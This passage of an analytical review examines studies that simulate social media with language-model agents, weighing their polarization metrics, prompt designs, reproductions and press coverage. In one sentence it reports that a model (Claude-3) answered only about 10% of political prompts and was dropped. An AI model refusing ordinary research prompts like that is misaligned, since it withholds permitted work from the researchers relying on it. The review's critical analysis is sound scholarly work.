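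But none of the feed changes affected the posts from followed accounts. A platform could apply bridging scores to all ten posts, and the effect might well be larger. There is some evidence on this point for chronological order, because agents with full personas still divided by party when Michailidis and colleagues tried a fully chronological feed. Neither paper has such evidence for a feed ranked entirely by bridging attributes.

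Real people may also respond more than these agents do. An agent prompted to hate the other party will probably pass over a post that a mild partisan would share. Because the personas are fixed, the simulation also can't capture slower effects, such as a user's views softening or hardening after months of reading the other side. Larooij and Törnberg tested each change separately, so they didn't measure the effects of combining them. A chronological feed that filtered out posts with low bridging scores, for example, might reduce inequality without strengthening partisan amplification.

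For these reasons, "upper bound" is too strong a description of the results. The changes may be extreme in form, but only data from people can show whether their effects are larger or smaller than those on a real platform. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They note that the Amsterdam simulation reproduces known social patterns, which is a check on the simulated environment, and they compare the effect of their own intervention with the results of a field experiment on people.

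### From the paper to the headlines

Larooij and Törnberg are fairly cautious about what the failures mean, writing that the problems "may be rooted" in platform architecture. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out users' experience, so it can't show whether a platform could improve debate and still keep people interested.

Much of the press coverage in August 2025 was less careful. Ars Technica ran the headline "Study: Social media probably can't be fixed," and Tangermann wrote that platforms "may be doomed to stay that way." PPC Land presented the architectural explanation as an established finding. Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* adds in its headline that the bots "ended up at war," although the researchers reported no measure of hostility. VICE's *Even Without Algorithms, Social Media Still Turns Us Into Partisan Monsters* said that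 the platform had no content recommendations.

Some of this came from the researchers themselves. Their paper says the problems arose without recommendation algorithms, yet it describes the chronological feed as a change that "removes algorithmic recommendations," which implies that the base model had some. Törnberg also told Ars Technica that "we didn't need to put any algorithms in." Tangermann quotes his remark that he has a hard time seeing conventional social media survive, but that remark was about a coming flood of AI-generated content, not the six tests.

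*Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (Richter, 2025), a news story in *Science*, states in its one-line summary that echo chambers and extreme voices "always emerged." This is accurate for echo chambers but too strong for extreme voices, since partisans had almost no advantage in one of the base runs and bridging substantially reduced their average advantage.

Feed changes that have weak effects on simulated users may still work on people. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes an experiment in which reordering people's feeds on X reduced polarization. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that a bridging feed, based on approval from both sides, increased agreement between liberal and conservative participants in some cases.

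## The Tsinghua simulation of agents who choose their contacts

In the Amsterdam simulation, an agent's politics never change. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, built a simulation in which agents revise their positions every round and decide which contacts to keep. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, they report that most agents leave the middle and form two opposed camps, although they are not prompted to prefer like-minded contacts.

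The study appeared in Nature Communications in October 2026, but the details below come from the revised preprint of May 2025. The main results seem not to have changed. Güler's *Yapay Zekâ Ajanları Siyasi Kamplar Oluşturabilir mi?*, a Turkish news report on the journal article, gives the same shares of neutral agents and the same figure for the most effective intervention.

### One round of conversation

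The main experiments use 1,000 agents that run on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each simulation covers one of three issues: support for the Republican or Democratic Party, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Each agent has only a position on a five-point scale (strongly left, moderately left, neutral, moderately right, strongly right) and a short text giving its reasons. The agents have no age, income, religion or biography.

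The starting positions roughly follow a bell curve, with 40% of agents neutral, 20% moderate on each side and 10% strong on each side. The starting network is a Watts–Strogatz small-world network, a ring in which agents have ties to their nearest neighbors, except for a few ties that the program moves at random to create shortcuts. The 1,000 agents have an average of four contacts each, or 2,000 ties in total. The program moves each tie with a probability of 0.001, so the network starts with about two shortcuts. Positions are random around the ring, so at first neighbors agree only by chance.

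Each round has three stages. In the self-expression stage, the language model writes a tweet of about 50 words to persuade an agent of the position the agent already holds, such as moderately right on gun control (favoring weaker controls). In the communication stage, the program shows the model this tweet with the position and reasons of one of the agent's contacts, and asks whether the agent would enjoy continuing to share its thoughts with that person. If not, the program replaces the contact with a random agent. The model then writes a message to persuade the other agent, or declines to. In the opinion update stage, the model reads the messages from the agent's contacts and chooses one of the five positions, with new reasons. Those reasons become the agent's self-expression in the next round.

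An agent can't search for allies under these rules. It can only drop a contact and take whoever comes next. That is a slow way to sort a network, but it can go a long way. Suppose that the two camps are equal in size and nobody is neutral, so half of all replacements are allies. Let s be the share of allies among an agent's contacts, and suppose that each round it drops a fraction a of its allies and a fraction b of its opponents. The mix stops changing when the agent swaps allies for opponents as often as it swaps opponents for allies:

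½ × s × a = ½ × (1 − s) × b, which gives s / (1 − s) = b / a

An agent that drops opponents four times as often as allies ends up with 80% allies. The number of contacts it drops per round affects how long the sorting takes, but not the final mix.

### How the middle emptied

Opinions moved clearly away from the starting distribution in fewer than ten rounds. By the end of the runs, around round 40, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents moved from neutral in both directions, but more of them moved to the left.

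Contact within each camp grew at the same time. At the start, 30% of agents leaned left and 30% leaned right, so 18% of random contacts would be within a camp (0.3² + 0.3²). By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of contacts were within a camp, depending on the issue. Some of this increase would occur without any preference for allies, because once no agents are neutral, at least half of random contacts are within a camp.

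Measures that correct for group size also rose, however. One of them, modularity, compares the share of ties inside communities with the share expected if the same agents formed ties at random. It passed 0.3, a common threshold for a clear division, on gun control and abortion, and rose less on party support. The sorting varied between agents. The median agent had 48.2% of its interactions with like-minded agents, and for 29.1% of agents the share was more than three-quarters. Piao and colleagues compare this with a study of Facebook, where the median user got 50.4% of content from like-minded sources and 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters from them.

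The evidence for unequal popularity is less convincing. Piao and colleagues say the network became scale-free, meaning that a few agents drew far more contacts than the rest. But the 20 most popular agents averaged only 9.38 incoming ties, against an overall average of 4. If 4,000 incoming ties were distributed among 1,000 agents at random, the top 20 would average about 9.6. In the Amsterdam base model, by contrast, the most popular account had about 29 times the average number of followers. The difference makes sense because the Tsinghua program has no feed that favors popular agents.

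The polarization score in this study needs some care. It is the average distance of agents from the neutral position:

P = Σ |k| × fₖ

Here k is a position from −2 to +2 and fₖ is the share of agents who hold it. The score measures how extreme the agents are, but it ignores which side they are on. Variance, which Jiang and colleagues used, does respond to a division. (On this wider scale its maximum is 4, where theirs was 1.)

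| Distribution of opinions | Average distance from neutral | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Half moderately left, half moderately right | 1 | 1 |
| Half strongly left, half strongly right | 2 | 4 |
| Three-quarters strongly left, one-quarter strongly right | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone strongly on the same side | 2 | 0 |

As a check, described in the last row, Piao and colleagues had their agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, and within ten rounds every agent strongly opposed the idea. They correctly call this a consensus without polarization, but their formula would give it the highest possible polarization score. A change in the score is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of opinions.

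### The lean to the left and the self-check

Piao and colleagues suspected that the larger left-leaning camp reflected a bias in GPT-3.5. To test this, they paired agents that already held the same opinion and had one argue for it. Neither agent had a reason to change sides, but right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right.

The agents' texts show how this happened. One strongly right-leaning agent read a message praising conservatives for valuing economic growth, personal responsibility and individual freedom. It then declared itself strongly left because, it said, liberals better matched its own values, and it listed the same three. Another agent, supposedly neutral, wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Such mistakes were most common in the opinion update stage and more common among right-leaning agents.

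The remedy was a self-check after each stage, in which the model judged whether the agent's text matched its position, whether its message was persuasive enough, or whether its change of opinion was plausible. If not, the model tried again, and after a set number of failures the agent skipped that stage. On average across five issues, more than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once. With the self-check in place, the agents still divided, but into camps of about equal size.

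Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarization comes from social interaction, not the model's inherent bias. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the imbalance between left and right came largely from the model. Balancing the two sides doesn't remove other biases that could contribute to polarization, such as a tendency to abandon neutral positions. The self-check also reduced inconsistency by only 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue and setting, so at least 47.8% of it always remained. And because agents re-examine a change of opinion and may then keep their old one, the self-check may make them more stubborn, which alone would help a right-leaning camp survive.

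The direction of the lean depends on the model. GPT-4o and the Chinese model ChatGLM also leaned left, but Meta's Llama-3 leaned right. The self-check reduced the imbalance in these models too. Piao and colleagues had to drop Anthropic's Claude-3 because it answered only about 10% of the political prompts. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports a drift to the right in many groups of agents that discussed political statements. A simulation's leaning is therefore poor evidence about which side's arguments would win among people.

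### What happened when agents could not choose their contacts

Piao and colleagues ran two versions of a control in which agents couldn't choose their contacts. In the static version, agents talked only with their original neighbors. In the random version, they talked with random partners every time. In both versions, one camp grew to about 75% of the agents, and the balanced division into two camps didn't form.

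Persuasion among these agents can eliminate moderate opinions without producing two comparable camps, which formed only when the agents could also drop their contacts. Piao and colleagues describe the self-organized network as critical to polarization, and the control supports that claim if polarization means a division into two sides.

A likely reason is that choosing contacts protects the smaller camp. Suppose that 60% of agents lean left and 40% lean right, and that each agent reads four messages a round. With random partners, a right-leaning agent gets at least three left-leaning messages about 48% of the time, and at least three right-leaning ones only 18% of the time. If many agents follow the majority of their messages, the right-leaning camp shrinks, and its remaining members become even more likely to receive mostly left-leaning messages. If instead 88% of a right-leaning agent's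 contacts are allies, the chance of three or more left-leaning messages falls to about 0.6%, so the camp can persist indefinitely.

This explanation fits the random version better than the static one. In a ring of fixed neighbors, small groups of right-leaning agents should support each other for some time, even if they are a minority overall. One camp dominated there too, which suggests that the model's own leaning was partly responsible. Comparing the control with a self-organized network whose agents had the same treatment would help, because self-organized networks without the self-check also ended up lopsided.

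A test with a lower model temperature supports the same conclusion as the control. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0.5, half the usual value, agents replaced only 1.32% of their ties per round, less than half the usual rate. The polarization score and the clustering of like-minded agents were both much lower. Agents also changed their opinions slightly less often, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the slower turnover of contacts is probably the main reason polarization and clustering fell.

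The starting conditions mattered much less than the freedom to change contacts. The agents still divided when Piao and colleagues began with a purely random network or one with a few highly connected agents. They also divided, more slowly, when 80% of agents were neutral at the start and none had a strong view. A run with 2,000 agents showed the same pattern.

### Whether the division was spontaneous

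The prompts shape what the agents do, and several push them away from moderate opinions, although Piao and colleagues describe the agents as developing "without any pre-assumed rules or mechanisms." No prompt in the main runs mentions echo chambers or tells an agent to avoid the other side.

Each agent plays someone who cares about the issue, and the prompt describes people as divided into five standpoints. The model then writes an argument for the agent's position, followed by a message to persuade someone else. This exchange is a kind of rivalry, even though agents gain nothing by winning. People who discuss politics also ask questions, concede points or change the subject, but the three stages leave little room for this.

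The opinion update prompt includes the question "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency." On party support, the neutral answer is that the agent does not have a tendency, so the question is biased against neutrality. This wording can't be the whole explanation, because more agents stayed neutral on party support than on either of the other two issues. Still, a request to decide could well encourage agents to pick a side on all three issues.

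The question about contacts has a similar weakness. When the model predicts whether an agent would enjoy further conversation with another, its input contains both agents' positions and reasons and almost nothing else about them. Two people might keep talking because they are cousins or support the same football team, but these agents have little besides politics to base the choice on. When Piao and colleagues asked agents for their impressions of one another, the agents rated allies highest and opponents lowest, and described opponents with words such as "rigid" and "opinionated."

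The flat-Earth run used the same procedure and ended in agreement, so the prompts don't force a division on every topic. This partly answers these objections, but the agents still went all the way to one end of the scale. That result fits the idea that the procedure encourages strong positions in general, and that agents split only where the model can produce plausible arguments for both sides. A direct test would keep everything else the same and have agents exchange views without trying to persuade anyone.

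Each agent's opinion is a label that it chooses. Piao and colleagues defend this as the usual way to measure political opinion in people, who also place themselves on scales. But their agents' labels and texts often disagreed, as with the neutral agent that strongly supported the Democrats. The program also puts the labels into the next round's prompts, so an agent that picks "moderately right" once is then told that this is its opinion and has to argue for it. The scale also can't record mixed views, such as supporting background checks but opposing a ban on rifles.

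Piao and colleagues ran further experiments meant to show that the agents polarize for human-like reasons. They told some agents that they had confirmation bias (a tendency to interpret information in line with what one already believes) or that they selectively sought out like-minded company. The polarization score was higher when more agents were given either trait. This shows that the model can act out a described trait, but not that the same trait influenced agents without the description.

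The ordinary runs are better evidence because the agents in them had no such descriptions. Agents that heard from more extreme allies tended to become more extreme themselves. Backfire, in which contact with opponents hardens an agent's position, occurred in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents.

The comparison with human opinion is loose. Using the self-check, Piao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.21 between the simulated distributions and three sets of Twitter data. They call this small because the human datasets they collected differ from each other by 0.45 on average. But when the human datasets vary that much, many different simulations would pass the test. For example, 9% of users were neutral in the Twitter data on gun control, compared with 43% in a Reddit dataset on politics.

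### Five interventions after the agents had divided

Piao and colleagues then tested whether they could reverse the division. They started from round 35 of the simulation on party support, when it had settled into a polarized state. They applied one of five changes until round 40 and compared the result with the same simulation without any change.

| Change | How it worked | Fall in polarization score |
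|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness prompt | Agents read that they do not have confirmation bias when they update their opinions | 11.8% |
| Neutral influencer | An influencer sends the same neutral messages to everyone | 8.8% |
| Moderate opposing contacts | Agents receive messages only from moderate members of the other camp | about 2% |
| Random contacts | Agents talk with random partners | small |
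| Diverse-contacts prompt | Agents read that they do not have selective exposure when they decide whether to keep a contact | limited |

The reductions are modest in absolute terms. If the score at round 35 was around 1.2, for example, a reduction of 11.8% would be 0.14, or a net 140 one-step moves toward the middle among 1,000 agents. Of the two most effective changes, the open-mindedness prompt produced more moderate agents, so the camps became milder, while the neutral influencer produced more neutral agents.

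Piao and colleagues conclude that encouraging open-mindedness is more effective than changing the network. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the open-mindedness prompt is a direct instruction about how to respond to a message, given when the agent chooses its new opinion, while a change of contacts affects the agent only through the arguments the new contacts happen to make. People also can't be expected to follow an instruction to be open-minded.

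Their follow-up shows how much the directness matters. They adapted a human experiment in which participants read about a fictitious study linking open-mindedness to success in life and then explained why the link might exist. In their version, 95% of the agents wrote an explanation supporting the link, compared with 80% of the human participants. The exercise alone reduced polarization by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. It had a clear effect only when the agents also heard exclusively from the opposing camp, and this combination reduced polarization more than opposing messages alone.

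Piao and colleagues attribute the weak result to most agents already being in echo chambers, where they rarely met an opposing view. That can't fully explain why a direct instruction worked without any change of contacts, although the follow-up used abortion, which divided the agents more sharply.

The prompt to seek diverse contacts failed because the program replaces a contact only after an agent rejects it, and an agent that welcomes different views has little reason to reject anyone. The network therefore stopped changing and kept its existing concentration of allies. The same prompt might have kept the network mixed if the agents had received it before they divided.

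Random contacts gave agents no such way to stay among allies, but only the right-leaning camp changed in response. This matches the control experiment, in which random contact let one camp dominate. A lower polarization score doesn't mean much here, since the score can fall when a minority gives way to the majority. Piao and colleagues also measured contact between the camps. The five changes compared differently on that measure, and the network interventions had the largest effects.

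(The paper's supplement ranks the diverse-contacts prompt among the two most effective changes, in contradiction to the main text. This is probably a slip, because the same supplement goes on to explain why the prompt did so little.)

Another experiment in the study gives a much larger effect for neutral influencers, a reduction of 28.2% compared with 8.8%, but the two designs differ in several ways. The larger figure comes from a simulation with 100 agents, and the smaller one from a simulation with 1,000. The influencers in the 100-agent simulation also seem to have been active while opinions were still forming, whereas the 8.8% comes from five rounds of messages to agents who had already divided. A larger effect is unsurprising if the neutral messages were preventing polarization rather than reversing it.

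The difference in group size could matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that the effects of interaction between language models change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. So we can't say how much of the gap between 8.8% and 28.2% is due to timing. Even the smaller effect came from heavy exposure to the influencer, which could send each agent up to two messages. If it sent two, an agent with four contacts would get a third of its messages from a single neutral source.

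The statistical tests may also make the results seem more certain than they are. For the follow-up on open-mindedness, Piao and colleagues report t-values of 4.18 (p = 0.0019) and 2.32 (p = 0.042). Both pairs are what we would expect from comparing six values with six others, and rounds 35 to 40 would supply exactly six values per condition. If the tests used those values, they treated successive rounds of a simulation as independent repetitions, even though successive rounds resemble each other because most agents keep their opinions. The small effects, such as the 2% for moderate opposing contacts, could easily change in a new run.

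### Paired unfollowing and following

*Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Luo and colleagues, also simulates opinions and ties that change together, starting from real networks. It uses about 1,000 active users from each of three datasets: Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines, Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. The agents have the users' past posts instead of an assigned opinion.

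At each step, one user reads a limited selection of posts and the language model writes a new post. With probability p, the user then unfollows one account and follows one of five candidates, whom the program usually draws at random. Each new tie replaces an old one, so who follows whom changes but the total number of ties stays about the same.

Gu and colleagues first tried a version without real data, in which agents started with numerical opinions on vaccines, mostly close to neutral. Agents running on ChatGPT split into opposing clusters, but those running on Google's Gemini drifted toward agreement in favor of vaccines. Agreement is also one of the typical outcomes that Zou describes. Gemini had trouble playing opponents of vaccination, and often wrote a neutral or supportive tweet even when the prompt called for a strongly negative one. This problem, which Piao and colleagues also found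 in right-leaning agents, led Gu and colleagues to use real posts instead of scores.

In the version with real data, the vaccine network became less divided when users changed ties more often, with modularity falling faster as p increased. This seems to contradict the Tsinghua control, in which two camps formed only if agents could change their contacts. The starting points probably explain the difference. The Tsinghua agents begin with random neighbors, so dropping opponents can only make the network more sorted. The vaccine network already consists of separate communities, so a user who replaces one tie with a choice from five random strangers will often link two communities. Final modularity was 0.745 when Gu and colleagues offered the candidates whose posts were most similar to the user's own, and 0.689 when they offered random candidates.

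Gu and colleagues measure opinion polarization as the absolute difference between the share of posts in favor and the share against. An even split between two hostile camps therefore scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1, which is a different flaw from the Tsinghua score's. They report that recommending friends of friends increases polarization and that recommending distant users reduces it, but these results show how one-sided the discussion became. Their modularity results are a better measure of division.

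With real data, Gu and colleagues could test whether the agents change as the actual users did, a test the Tsinghua simulation lacks. The five language models they tried usually matched the structure of the real networks more closely than a conventional equation-based model did. But a simulation can match a real network partly by changing few of its ties. The best setting for Bluesky, p = 0.03, produces only about 60 changes of ties among 1,000 users over 2,000 steps.

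Opinions were much harder to predict. Among users who actually changed their stance, the models identified the new stance 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The choice of ties also depended heavily on the model. Given the same user and options, two models agreed on both whom to unfollow and whom to follow only about 30% of the time.

In the vaccine simulation with GPT-4o-mini, the model that Larooij and Törnberg used, the main communities moved closer together over time, while the real communities stayed clearly apart. The Amsterdam networks were probably more divided than real ones, but their agents' prompts included the love-and-hate lines, whereas Gu and colleagues gave their agents only a user's recent posts.

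## An echo-chamber result on fixed networks, its reproduction and a robustness audit

The Tsinghua agents formed two balanced camps only when they could drop their contacts. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that opinions polarized even when agents kept the same neighbors throughout a run and changed only their beliefs. The team first posted the paper in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. In 2026, two other teams examined how much such results depend on a simulation's settings. One rebuilt Wang and colleagues' simulation, and the other audited an echo-chamber simulation of its own.

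### Fifty agents with fixed neighbors

The original simulation has 50 agents that run on GPT-4o-mini. Each has a gender, an age between 18 and 64, a level of education and five personality traits. Each trait is equally likely to be the positive or the negative version. Each agent also has a belief between −2 (strong opposition) and +2 (strong support) about a single issue, such as euthanasia. The starting beliefs are spread evenly over the scale.

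On each simulated day, an agent reads the opinions of some of its neighbors. The language model summarizes them in a short-term memory, merges the summary into a long-term memory, and then writes the agent's new opinion and belief. A run lasts 30 days.

Wang and colleagues compare small-world and scale-free networks to random graphs. Small-world networks have tight clusters and a few shortcuts, while scale-free networks have a few hubs. In a random graph, every pair of agents has the same chance of a tie, so there are no clear clusters or hubs.

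A simple recommender lets an agent hear only from neighbors whose beliefs are within 2 points of its own. This filter is mild. If beliefs are whole numbers from −2 to +2, it blocks 6 of the 25 possible combinations of reader and neighbor. An agent at +2 hears from neighbors at 0, +1 and +2, and one at +1 hears from all neighbors except those at −2.

In an evenly mixed population, an agent at +2 can hear neighbors whose positions average +1, and an agent at +1 can hear neighbors whose positions average +0.5. An agent that only averaged what it heard would therefore drift toward the middle, even with the filter on. If agents become more extreme, the main cause must be how the language model responds to arguments.

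One agent's history gives an idea of how that happens. It began with a fairly objective view of euthanasia, moved to moderate rejection by day 3 because of concerns about ethics and possible abuse, and reached strong rejection by day 8. By then its long-term memory held a contact's argument about the inherent value of life.

### Three measures and a small example

Wang and colleagues use three measures. Polarization is the variance of beliefs, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues:

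P = (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here N is the number of agents, vᵢ is the belief of agent i and v̄ is the average belief. Global disagreement compares each agent with its neighbors:

D = (1/2N) Σᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the average squared difference between agent i's belief and the beliefs of its neighbors. The third measure, the neighbor correlation index (NCI), is the correlation across all agents between an agent's belief and the average belief of its neighbors:

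NCI = corr(vᵢ, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average belief of agent i's neighbors. This definition of the NCI follows the paper's verbal description because the printed formula sums correlations between single pairs of beliefs, and a correlation between two single numbers is undefined. A positive NCI means that agents tend to resemble their neighbors.

Suppose six agents form a ring, each with two neighbors. Three hold +1 and three hold −1, so the polarization is 1 regardless of their order. If each camp sits together, four agents have one neighbor from each camp and a dᵢ of 2, while the two in the middle of their camps have a dᵢ of 0. Global disagreement is 8/12, or 0.67. If the camps alternate, every dᵢ is 4.

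| Beliefs around the ring | Polarization | Global disagreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| +2, +2, +2, −2, −2, −2 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.58 |

The last row shows a weakness of global disagreement as a measure. The agents are arranged exactly as in the first row, but disagreement is four times as high because their beliefs are twice as extreme. A change in disagreement can therefore reflect a change in how agents sort themselves, in how extreme their beliefs are, or both.

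Dividing disagreement by polarization separates the two. The ratio D/P is about 1 when neighbors are no more alike than random pairs, because the average squared difference between two unrelated beliefs is twice the variance and D includes a factor of one half. The ratio is 0.67 in both the first and last rows.

### The original result and its reproduction

In 2026, Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in their own software with the same language model and averaged five runs. The table shows the changes from the start to the end of a run, with the original figure first and the reproduction second.

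| Network | Polarization | Global disagreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.584 / +0.520 | −0.185 / +0.023 | +0.400 / +0.296 |
| Scale-free | +0.584 / +0.590 | −0.471 / −0.362 | +0.670 / +0.579 |
| Random | +0.936 / +0.460 | +0.164 / +0.048 | +0.486 / +0.353 |

Wang and colleagues looked for higher polarization and higher NCI together with lower disagreement. They found this combination on the small-world and scale-free networks but not on the random graph, where disagreement rose. They conclude that the first two networks foster echo chambers and that the random graph resists them. Since real social networks resemble the first two, they argue that the architecture of social media and its recommendation systems play a major role in forming echo chambers.

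The reproduction is close on the scale-free network, but on the small-world network disagreement no longer falls, so by the original criteria this network now looks like the random graph. Sarangi and colleagues call the result a qualitative reproduction. They also ran the original program and again got different numbers with the same general trends, so their reimplementation is probably not the main reason for the differences. Language models respond partly at random, and the companies that host them can change how they behave.

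The evidence for treating the random graph as an exception was weak from the start. Polarization rose by 0.936 there, more than on either of the other networks. Disagreement would have risen by about the same amount if neighbors had been no more alike than random pairs, but it rose by only 0.164. If both measures started near 2, as we would expect from evenly spread beliefs, the ratio of disagreement to polarization (D/P) ended at about 0.74 on the random graph, 0.70 on the small-world network and 0.59 on the scale-free one. Neighbors became more alike relative to random pairs on all three networks, and the rise in NCI also suggests this.

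Wang and colleagues also ran two numerical models on the same three networks. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, polarization fell by 0.22 to 0.24 on all three networks. Under a bounded-confidence rule, it fell on the small-world network, rose by 0.24 on the scale-free one and barely changed on the random graph. Wang and colleagues take the larger increases among LLM agents than in the numerical models as a sign of greater realism, because polarization tends to accompany echo chambers in real life. But Jiang and colleagues found the opposite order, so neither order can be a general property of LLM agents.

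A check on the personas is also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues expected agents with high agreeableness and neuroticism to be easier to influence, and their beliefs did change more, by an average of 1.09 points compared with 0.83. With a standard deviation of 0.9 and at most 50 agents in total, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.25, so the 0.26-point gap could easily be chance.

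### Whether exposure or the network carries the effect

Sarangi and colleagues then kept the scale-free network and changed only whose opinions an agent reads. Under similar exposure, which is the original rule, agents read neighbors with beliefs close to their own. Under opposing exposure, they mostly read neighbors with distant beliefs, and under random exposure, the program chooses neighbors without regard to belief. The starting values in the table are the final values minus the reported changes.

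| Scale-free network | Polarization | NCI | Global disagreement | D/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.132 | −0.197 | 2.590 | 1.21 |
| Similar exposure | 2.722 | 0.382 | 2.228 | 0.82 |
| Random exposure | 2.431 | 0.447 | not reported | – |
| Opposing exposure | 1.796 | 0.412 | 1.557 | 0.87 |

Exposure has a large effect on polarization. The final values under similar and opposing exposure differ by 0.93, whereas the increases on the three networks differ by at most 0.13. Random exposure still produced about half the increase of similar exposure, so a large part of the polarization occurs without a filter. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues also mention that the echo-chamber effect remained when they removed the recommender, which hints at the same result.

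NCI, which measures how alike neighbors are, rose by about 0.6 under all three rules, including the one that shows agents their opponents. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that opposing views may create new agreement within neighborhoods instead of making the neighborhoods more mixed.

This could happen simply because agents whose neighbors mostly disagree with them read many opposing opinions and may adopt them, while agents whose neighbors mostly agree with them read few and keep their views. Both then resemble their neighbors. Persuasion on a fixed network tends to make neighbors alike whatever the feed, and NCI also rose in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs while polarization fell. A higher NCI is therefore weak evidence of an echo chamber unless beliefs also stay far apart.

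NCI rose by 0.58 on the scale-free network and by 0.30 and 0.35 on the other two, but this difference may be due to the starting values more than the shape of the network. The scale-free runs started at −0.197, which means that agents tended to differ from their neighbors. With 50 agents, chance can easily produce a correlation of that size. If the other two networks started near 0, all three ended with similar values, between 0.30 and 0.38.

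The same applies to disagreement. If the small-world and random runs began with the same beliefs but with unrelated neighbors, they ended with D/P ratios of 0.81 and 0.84, close to the scale-free network's 0.82. The apparent advantage of the scale-free network may come largely from its starting draw. Running several draws on each network would settle the question, as would testing the exposure rules on the other two networks.

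Wang and colleagues also tested two remedies on the scale-free network. In the active nudge, an agent that expresses an extreme view reads an opinion from the other side. In the passive nudge, it reads a general message, for example that issues are rarely black and white. Wang and colleagues report that both nudges reduced extreme beliefs and NCI. In the reproduction, opposing exposure also reduced polarization but not NCI, so the evidence that hearing the other side reduces extremity is stronger than the evidence that it reduces sorting.

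### Memory, reminders and the language model

In the original design, agents exchange opinions directly. Sarangi and colleagues replaced this with a platform like Twitter, where agents can post, repost, reply and like before they answer a question about their belief. Polarization rose by 0.858, more than in the direct exchange, and NCI reached 0.411. The result therefore doesn't depend on the artificial daily exchange of opinions.

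The result depends on how the agents remember. The original prompts remind each agent of its last opinion and belief when it forms a new one, much as the Tsinghua program gives agents their own labels. Sarangi and colleagues removed this reminder, replaced the two-part memory with a simple list of observations, and switched to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Model and memory | Reminder | Polarization | NCI | D/P | Average change in belief per step |
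|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, two-part | yes | 2.990 | 0.411 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, two-part | no | 2.695 | 0.295 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | yes | 2.641 | 0.193 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | no | 2.391 | 0.120 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, two-part | yes | 2.605 | −0.110 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, two-part | no | 2.485 | −0.114 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, simple | yes | 2.437 | 0.034 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
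| Qwen, simple | no | 2.298 | 0.033 | 1.01 | 0.07 |

All eight versions ended above the starting polarization of 2.132, so the increase is robust across these designs, but its size varies. With GPT-4o-mini, removing both the reminder and the two-part memory eliminates about 70% of the increase. Sarangi and colleagues think that the reminder anchors an agent to its earlier statements, and that repeated summaries turn what it has read into a coherent story about itself, which makes its beliefs steadier and more extreme.

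Echo chambers are much less robust than polarization. The Qwen agents became more extreme, but their D/P ratios stayed at about 1 or slightly above, so neighbors were no more alike than random pairs. With the same network and rules, a study that used only Qwen would have reported polarization without echo chambers.

### The May 2026 audit

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, first posted in May 2026, tests settings that researchers often choose without much discussion. Ye, Cao and two colleagues used the simulation in which 100 agents with fixed stances discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. The fixed network has a few hubs and averages eight neighbors per agent. In each of 15 rounds, an active agent reads recent posts by its neighbors and can post, repost, reply or do nothing.

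The audit measures whom agents repost and reply to. One measure is the share of these interactions that stay within a group (opponents of regulation, supporters or neutral agents). The other is stance assortativity, which corrects this share for chance in the same way as Coleman's index:

r = (w − e) / (1 − e)

Here w is the share of interactions within groups, and e is the share expected if agents ignored stance but the numbers of interactions each group sent and received stayed the same.

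The researchers changed one setting at a time and ran each version 30 times with GPT-5.2, a 2025 OpenAI model.

| Setting | Stance assortativity | Interactions within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily of the starting network: low, medium, high | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Hubs held by opponents or by supporters of regulation | no significant change | 69.0%, 75.9% |
| Chance that an agent is active: 0.3 or 0.5 | no significant change | no significant change |
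| Memory window: 2 or 4 rounds | no significant change | no significant change |
| Feed size: 5 or 10 posts | 0.247, 0.277 | 54.2%, 56.8% |

To vary homophily, the program swaps the ends of pairs of ties. If A has a tie to B, and C has a tie to D, it can link A to D and C to B instead. Every agent keeps the same number of ties, but the network becomes more or less sorted by stance. A small change in this initial sorting doubled the final assortativity.

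This is the only one of the five tests that reversed a conclusion. The researchers count a within-group share above 50% as an echo chamber, so they find one at medium and high homophily but not at low. The reversal depends on that threshold. With three groups, the share expected by chance is well below 50%, and the reported averages imply that it was about 37% in the low-homophily runs. The actual share in those runs was 46.2%, so they were already more sorted than chance, as their positive assortativity also shows. Measured against chance, an echo chamber already existed at low homophily and was stronger at the higher levels.

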